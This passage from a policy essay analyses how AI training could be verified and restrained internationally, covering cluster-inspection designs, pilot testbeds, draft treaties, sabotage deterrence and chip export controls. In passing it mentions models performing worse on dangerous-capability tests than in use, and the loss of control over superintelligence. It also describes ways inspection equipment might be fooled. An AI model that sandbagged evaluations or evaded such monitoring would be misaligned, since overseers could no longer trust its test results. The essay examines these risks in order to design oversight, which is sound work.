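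2. The inspector receives only the hashes. The operator keeps the data, and cannot change it later without changing its hash.
3. The inspector picks some hashes at random. The operator feeds the matching data into a sealed set of computers inside its own data centre.
4. Computers belonging to the operator, the inspector and a third party each rerun the work. They check that it gives the declared result and that it obeyed the rules.
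5. If they agree, a minimal verdict leaves the room. The operator sees everything that the inspector's equipment sends out, and can stop it if it contains anything else.

The sampling works as it does for missing chips. If one piece of work in a thousand breaks the rules, 2,300 random checks have a 90% chance of including at least one violation. The only parts both sides have to trust are simple ones, such as a glass splitter that sends a beam of light down two fibres, and an expert can examine these parts under a microscope.

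The design relies on physical security instead of trusted chips. Somebody has to watch who enters the data centre, inspect the cables and make sure that no radio signal carries data around the taps. Cankaya admits that a malicious device could still leak one bit of information each time it deliberately caused a fault, so the parties would have to agree on how many faults to tolerate. They would also have to agree on how to decide whether a mismatch came from cheating, a software error or a cosmic ray. Cankaya cites the mistaken intelligence about Iraq as a warning against punishing a party on ambiguous technical evidence.

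*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, describes a related design that monitors only the data centre's link to the outside world. Neither system can detect an undeclared data centre.

### Pilots at the end of 2026

Nobody has tested a complete system of this kind at the scale of a leading company's data centre. The two most advanced pilots belong to small companies, and neither seems to have published results yet.

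Lucid Computing plans to fit verification equipment to two servers, each containing eight H100 chips, at a government-funded research institute. According to its *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, the equipment should establish where the chips are, what kind of work they do and which model they have loaded. Specialists at the institute will then try to defeat it, for example by faking power readings or moving chips without permission. They will write their own test plan, which Lucid will not see in advance, and the partners have promised to publish failures as well as successes. Lucid allows 18 months for the project. The company had fifteen staff when it raised $13 million in November 2026, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Lucid Computing's $13M Bet* (2026).

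One of Lucid's targets is to estimate computing from power use with an error of at most 10%. At the 10,000-chip data centre above, a 10% error over 90 days could conceal nearly four forbidden training runs. Power readings of that accuracy could support other evidence but could not replace it. Lucid states that sixteen chips are far fewer than in a leading cluster, that nobody has worked out how to scale up to 100,000, and that the result will not be ready for use in a treaty.

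The other company, Amodo, is building a system on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips that taps the network and reruns samples of the work, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. Rerunning is difficult because the same model can give slightly different answers to the same input. Chips round off numbers, so the order of additions affects the result. Researchers have built prototypes that overcome this for inference, but the evidence for training is less developed.

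According to Lucid, Amodo's own survey of the field found the basic algorithms well advanced, but the security of the servers that rerun the work, the installation of taps and the physical audits "not on track", and attempts to break such systems had not begun. Amodo has also tried wiping a rack's memory, which would show that no hidden program or model remained there, but the first test reportedly took about a day and left part of the memory untouched.

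Governments are still at an early stage of cooperating on AI safety. The United States and China planned to use talks around the November summit in Shenzhen to discuss warning each other about AI safety problems and sharing test methods, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). An emergency channel that senior officials had discussed in September was not yet working. China also has reason to distrust American inspection tools. In 2025 it rebuked Nvidia after American lawmakers proposed tracking AI chips and disabling them remotely, according to Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (2026).

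### Outside evaluators at AI companies

Some AI companies already work with outside evaluators by agreement. *AViD Workshop 2026* names the UK AI Security Institute, a government agency, and the evaluation groups METR, Apollo and SecureBio. These evaluators often have few resources and see little of how a company develops its models. At the workshop, Koen van der Veen of OpenMined discussed a way to give evaluators more access without requiring the company to reveal its model or the evaluators to reveal their tests, some of which may be secret.

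An evaluation is of little use if the company later runs a different model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has promised to develop a prototype that would link each answer to the model weights that produced it. An auditor could then confirm that the model in use is the one evaluators tested. Companies also have their own reason to want this, since it would help them notice if an employee had tampered with a model.

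Small evaluators can examine the models of much richer companies, which is some evidence that inspectors can get access without being more powerful than the developers they inspect. It is weaker evidence about enforcement, because an evaluator that needs a company's consent for access cannot penalise the company and can at most criticise it in public. Public criticism would matter to a company that depends on customers and investors, but much less to a government with a secret project. It is also easier for a company to open its work to an evaluator than to a rival.

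### Whether the inspector must be ahead in AI

An inspector could be well behind the inspected state in AI and still do most of this work. Counting chips and checking cables take ordinary technical skill. Rerunning samples takes a small cluster, perhaps three racks in Cankaya's design, and the operator supplies the model.

Trusted instruments are harder to obtain. Cankaya's system works only if each side has computers it trusts, and a country that buys all its advanced chips from its rival may have none. Cankaya would let such a country use untrusted chips for the heavy calculation, as long as a simple trusted device gives them the input, withholds the operator's declared answer and compares the results. Without the declared answer, the chips cannot fake a match. Such a device requires a modest electronics industry or a reliable supplier, which is much less than a lead in AI.

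Knowledge of AI matters most in setting the limit. If the inspected laboratory has found a way to train dangerous models with a sixteenth of the operations, an inspector who does not know this will watch the wrong sites. The inspector also needs to understand current models to test them for dangerous abilities, especially if a model can perform worse in a test than in use. An authority could get much of this knowledge by recruiting engineers from the industry, as the Argentine-Brazilian agency does, and by interviewing the laboratory's staff. It would need to know roughly as much as the best laboratories, but not more.

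An intelligence advantage helps find hidden AI sites, as it helped find secret nuclear plants. Two equally matched rivals could again supply tips about each other.

A large lead might even make inspection less likely. The War on the Rocks article argues that monitoring appeals to two rivals when neither expects a lead to last. A state that thought its lead would be permanent would have little reason to agree to inspection, because opening its data centres would give up part of its advantage.

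## Whether one AI power must get ahead before it can hold others back

Choussat argues for acting early because training costs are falling, which increases the number of builders an authority has to watch. An authority that is ahead would know which technologies are coming before others could build them, and could deny those builders the means. If even one of the resulting weapons has no defence, a single builder who escapes control can cause a catastrophe, however many others the authority has caught.

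### What four years do to the cost

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) uses an estimate that the number of operations needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, if the price of computing stays constant, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $12 million in four years.

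The estimate comes from Anson Ho and colleagues, whose *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) covers models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the operations needed halved about every eight months, but their data were consistent with anything from five to 14 months. Over four years, the operations needed would fall about 11-fold at the slowest of those rates and nearly 800-fold at the fastest.

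| Time for the operations needed to halve | Fall per year | Cost of a $1 billion run after four years |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8-fold | $93 million |
| 8 months | 2.8-fold | $16 million |
| 5 months | 5.3-fold | $1.3 million |

Cheaper chips would lower all three figures. If the price of an operation also fell by a quarter each year, $16 million would become about $5 million. The rate itself may have risen since 2023. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since the summer, mainly because AI now helps build the next generation (*We Must Pace the Frontier*).

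These sums cover only the final training run. A developer also pays for staff, data and failed experiments, so a newcomer would need more money than the table shows. But a newcomer who can copy an existing model needs much less. Once a company publishes a model's weights, anybody with enough chips to run the model has its abilities without training anything.

At $16 million, the possible buyers include most governments and a cult as rich as Aum Shinrikyo was. Suppose an authority will accept a 1% chance that at least one builder escapes detection. With ten possible builders, its chance of missing each one can be at most about one in 1,000, and with a thousand, about one in 100,000. Under the strictest of the IAEA's usual settings for spot checks, the chance of a miss is one in ten.

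This is a good reason to start controlling the technology early, but it doesn't show who should do it or whether the controller has to be ahead of everyone else.

### How much warning a lead buys

The same rate gives a rough measure of a lead in time. If the operations needed halve every eight months, a developer that can afford R times as much computing as its nearest follower reaches a given ability earlier by

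8 months × log₂ R

A tenfold advantage gives an authority a lead of about 27 months. In that time it could learn what the new models make possible, prepare vaccines or software repairs, and decide which chips to track. That is a real technological advantage, but a well-funded international laboratory could hold it as easily as a single state.

No country seems to have a lead that long. The United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity and China 15%, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026). By the formula, that fivefold advantage gives a lead of 19 months. But Amodei, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), says American laboratories are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The formula assumes that the leader uses its extra chips for bigger training runs and that followers cannot copy its models. But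 Chinese developers can train their models on the answers of American ones, and spies can steal weights.

A lead of six to 12 months is hardly a lasting advantage. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped on its own, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China stopped together, the next country would probably need a couple of years to catch up. On these estimates, the two countries together have a much longer lead over everyone else than either has over the other.

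### Two leaders acting together

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival. Their draft treaty would stop the development of superintelligence, possibly for decades, under a coalition led by the United States and China. The rules depend on the size of a training run.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
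| Up to 10²² operations | Free |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it, and it may use only listed methods |
| More than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| More than 10²³ operations of further training on an older model | Banned |

The upper limit was already below the frontier when they wrote. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model of early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations.

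Members would have 120 days to move every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s to declared sites. Today, 16 H100s would need at least two years to complete a banned training run. But after three years of threefold improvement a year, a single H100 could do the work that takes 16 today, and inspectors cannot visit every building that might hold one chip.

The draft therefore bans research into better algorithms and more efficient chips. Inspectors would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in organisations that might do forbidden work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, few enough for intelligence agencies to watch a good share of them. They say restricting research is normally a bad idea and admit that a few people with ordinary computers could escape notice. A single discovery can matter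 a great deal. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of average progress.

An Executive Council would govern the treaty, and its only members at first would be the United States and China. Both would have to agree to any decision, including one to carry out a challenge inspection. If they approved an inspection, the host would have to admit the inspectors within 24 hours. Either country could therefore block an inspection of itself, which a member of the Chemical Weapons Convention cannot do alone. To compensate, the draft lets each country run its own intelligence effort and gives both everything the treaty's technical staff learn. A veto would be a warning, though Coe and Vaynman's work on Iraq shows that outsiders can easily misread a refusal.

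Countries that stay out would get no AI chips and no equipment to make them. If a member had credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence, it could take what the draft calls "protective actions". It could sabotage the project through computer networks, seize the chips, or bomb the hardware. Except in emergencies, it would first have to try measures such as sanctions, and it would have to say publicly what would make it stop. The draft rules out annexation and regime change, and the other members promise not to retaliate. The Council would review each action afterwards, so the United States and China could each veto a finding against itself.

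All of this depends on the two countries together being stronger than everyone else. They have about 90% of the world's AI computing capacity, and Scher and colleagues expect them to attract nearly every other state and to suppress dangerous projects in the rest. The two would be roughly equal in power, and each would check the other with its own spies and inspectors. The draft thus keeps the part of Choussat's claim that requires superiority over outsiders, but drops the idea that one power must be stronger than all the others.

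A hostile outsider with nuclear weapons would test the design. If Russia refused to join, the coalition could hardly bomb its data centres without risking nuclear war, just as the United States could hardly bomb North Korea's reactors in 1994 without risking an attack on Seoul. The coalition would have to rely on denying Russia chips, which works only as long as Russia cannot make good enough ones itself.

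### Threats of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes a way to restrain an AI race without a treaty. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, where Choussat works, wrote it with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang. They argue that a government has reason to sabotage a rival's rush to build superintelligence, because the rival may dominate everyone else if it succeeds, and everyone is in danger if it loses control of what it builds. The government would begin with spying and covert cyberattacks and strike data centres only as a last resort. A rival that expects this has little to gain from rushing. The paper calls the result mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

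Whether a government would carry out a threat to sabotage a rival's project depends on how likely it thinks the project is to give the rival a decisive advantage. Suppose the government would lose 100 if that happened, and puts the chance at 60%. Sabotage would cut the chance to 20%, but carries a one in four risk of a war in which the government would lose 80. Sabotage reduces the expected loss from the rival's advantage by 40 and adds an expected loss of 20 from war, so the government goes ahead. If the chance was only 10% and sabotage would cut it to 3%, the reduction is 7 and the added loss is still 20, so the government does nothing. The threat therefore deters a sudden rush much better than it deters slow progress, and a rival that advances in small steps may never trigger it.

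Neither side needs to be stronger to hold the other back. Each has to be able to see what the other is building and damage it. Data centres depend on power lines and cooling equipment that are hard to protect, which makes them easier to damage. The United States and the Soviet Union were in a similar position after they reached nuclear parity, when neither could attack without facing retaliation.

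Detecting dangerous work may be the harder part. From outside, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks like one that is answering questions about recipes, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* A government that cannot tell the difference may attack a harmless site or miss a dangerous one. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest agreeing in advance on which steps count as escalation, building data centres away from cities, and increasing openness between rivals, including through inspections. But inspectors may not be allowed to stay long in a place that their own government threatens to bomb. In Iran, the strikes ended inspectors' access to the bombed plants.

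Sabotage also does little against many small builders. To deal with them, *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes something like nuclear nonproliferation, in which governments keep advanced chips and model weights away from terrorists and other dangerous groups. The great powers would have to do this together, or at least not undermine each other's efforts.

### Whether the race is worth winning

The threat of sabotage assumes that some government will want to race. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a government that understood the reasons usually given for racing would refuse to. Those reasons assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, strong enough to defeat even a nuclear power's deterrent, and that governments know this and act rationally to survive.

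If both are true, a rival that expects to lose the race has a strong reason to attack before it ends. A state could avoid this only if its rivals did not understand the stakes, did not know about the project, or still expected to win. If they did not understand the stakes, there would be no need to race. A project of this size would be very hard to hide. If the race were close enough for both sides to hope for victory, the leader would have no time to be careful. The same assumptions also raise the danger of losing control of the system. Losing control of an AI that could overwhelm every army would be catastrophic, and an AI could gain such an advantage only by improving extremely fast, which would leave engineers little time to learn to control it.

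Katzke and Futerman conclude that the situation is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their example, both sides get 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If a state believes its rival will hold back with probability p, holding back is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p). Holding back is at least as good as racing when p is at least 1/9, or about 11%. Inspectors would only have to make cooperation reasonably likely, and Katzke and Futerman think the fear of war might be "enforcement enough".

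The result depends heavily on the value of racing alone. If that value is x, the state should hold back when

p ≥ 1/(11 − x)

| Value of being the only one to race (x) | Confidence needed that the rival holds back |
|---|---|
| 2 | 11% |
| 6 | 20% |
| 9 | 50% |
| 10 | 100% |
| More than 10 | No confidence is enough |

Some leaders talk as if x were very high. Trump has said "Whoever wins AI, wins", and his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that if China took the lead "nothing else would matter". Trump has also called the fear of AI a hoax. A government that sees a large gain from winning and little danger in the technology has different incentives from those described in *The Manhattan Trap*.

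Such a government would also have little reason to accept inspectors, as the War on the Rocks article argued. Its author, Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, adds that some Cold War treaties rested partly on both sides accepting that neither could escape the other's weapons. A race that might end in a permanent monopoly lacks that basis, and verification cannot create an interest in restraint that the parties don't have. On this view, Choussat's order of events is a poor route to inspection, because a state far enough ahead to impose inspection on others will be the one least willing to accept it.

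Katzke and Futerman would answer that rivals would intervene before anyone got that far. Their figures show how verification could change a decision. If the United States sees a 10% chance that it would lose control of its own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it does not, it will build. If inspectors can bring its estimate of China's chance below 10%, then by the same reasoning it will stop.

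Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject cooperation altogether. Michaela Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded semiconductor companies. They argue that American courts would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would ensure that nobody enforced it in China. China is behind in models and chips, so slowing everyone else would suit it. They cite Germany's evasion of the Versailles Treaty and Soviet violations of nuclear treaties. They also think verification is nearly impossible, because the same model can write a legal brief and help design a protein.

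Dodge and Hochberg's history is fair, though, as they say themselves, the Allies detected much of Germany's cheating but lacked the will to act on it. Their case against verification conflicts with their own proposal that Washington deny China advanced chips, remote access to data centres, chipmaking tools and skilled people. Officials would have to know where the chips are and who uses them, which is most of what inspectors would need to know to verify a limit on training. They also describe how badly this works at present, citing a fraud case in Singapore over servers with restricted chips and eleven Chinese organisations that sought such chips through cloud services. If smugglers can evade export controls that easily, they could undermine a treaty, but they could also undermine a lead that depends on those controls.

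### Chips as leverage

The most prominent proposal for combining a lead with restraint is Amodei's. In September 2026 he proposed that American companies slow down together and that Washington then seek an agreement with Beijing. His plan for China has four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. One level is a speed limit on using AI to build better AI, which he compares with the SALT treaties and considers only just possible, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). The New Indian Express objects that satellites can count missiles, but nobody has built a device that measures how fast an AI is improving itself.

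In November Amodei outlined a US law. Companies would have to assess the risks of training and using powerful models, submit them to outside tests and give evaluators the same access as employees. The government could block models it judged unsafe. Developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to build its successor, and could exceed set levels of ability only if their safety measures kept up (Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026)). Amodei rejects a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first" (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

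The head of Anthropic wants to protect America's lead in AI by stopping shipments of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China and cutting off its remote access to data centres, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). The lead would give American companies room to be careful. Anthropic also competes with the Chinese laboratories that these controls would slow.

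The American lead is small for this purpose. Two 90-day delays could use up a six-month lead if Chinese developers did not wait, although the delays would apply only to building successors and companies could do other work during them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the lead is larger than Amodei says and leaves room for precautions. Critics such as the Democratic congressman Greg Casar consider a slowdown inadequate and want to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control.

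A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Chinese laboratories had been renting Nvidia chips abroad that they could not import. The Business Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese laboratory Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to these rented chips entirely.

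By the earlier formula, cutting a rival's computing in half delays it by about eight months, so further delay requires further cuts. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the half-life of American and allied control over the key supplies is five to ten years. The New Indian Express also reports a preprint from the Belgian university KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, that models a race between a leader and a laggard. In one outcome, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to overtake it. In the model, the laggard stops doing this if it comes to see a catastrophe as worse, but not if its chip supply is cut.

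The United States could also use chips to bargain for inspections. Governments that sold reactors got customers to accept safeguards in return, and Washington could offer licences to Chinese companies whose data centres admit inspectors. A complete embargo removes that option, because China would have no chip purchases to lose by refusing. It also pushes China to make its own chips, which foreign inspectors would find harder to count than Nvidia's sales. The more the United States uses its market power to slow China, the less it can use that power to get inspectors in.

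The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, recommends both policies to keep the United States in the lead and talks in which Washington and Beijing would develop joint guidelines and prepare verification measures. The two aims are compatible as long as China believes that the lead has a limit.

### Who would check the winner

A state that got far enough ahead to control everyone else's AI would also have power over its own citizens. Katzke and Futerman point out that a small group, perhaps one company or part of the security services, would control such a system and gain the same advantage over the rest of the country that the country had over its rivals. This would make a coup much easier. The winner would have built the system quickly and in secret, giving courts, voters and legislators little chance to set limits. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any limits could hold and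 describe the best remaining outcome as enlightened despotism, which is what the United States was racing to prevent.

The November proposals raised the same question on a smaller scale. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, complained that Amodei wrote pages about aligning AI and nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off (Freedom Bunker). Such rules might apply to Le Pogam's business, but the objection does not depend on that. Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026) asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make all other sources of national strength irrelevant.

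A defender of a dominant authority can argue that, even if it might become oppressive, it would be a smaller risk than a thousand groups that could each kill millions of people. That is a serious argument, but the authority's advantage has to last, so its own risk accumulates. If there were a 1% chance each year that it came under the control of people who could not be removed, the chance over fifty years would be 39%, though nobody knows the real annual figure. This accumulating risk is a reason to prefer arrangements that other parties can end, and a strategic advantage over everyone else is by definition hard for them to end.

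Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty could help an authoritarian government, since it centralises computing and tracks researchers. They reply that without the treaty, between one and ten people might end up in control of superintelligence. They suggest narrow powers, public reporting and shared control as safeguards. In their draft, the United States and China can each veto the other's proposals, so neither could easily use the treaty's institutions for its own ends.

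The veto protects other countries much less. The Council may invite them to its debates and admit new members, but at the start they would have no vote on the limits, the inspections or the bombing of a suspected site. They could stay outside, but would then get no chips. The consultants of 1946 tried to avoid this kind of dependence by spreading the dangerous atomic plants among nations. A larger council with majority voting would do something similar for AI, if Washington and Beijing were willing to let other countries outvote them.
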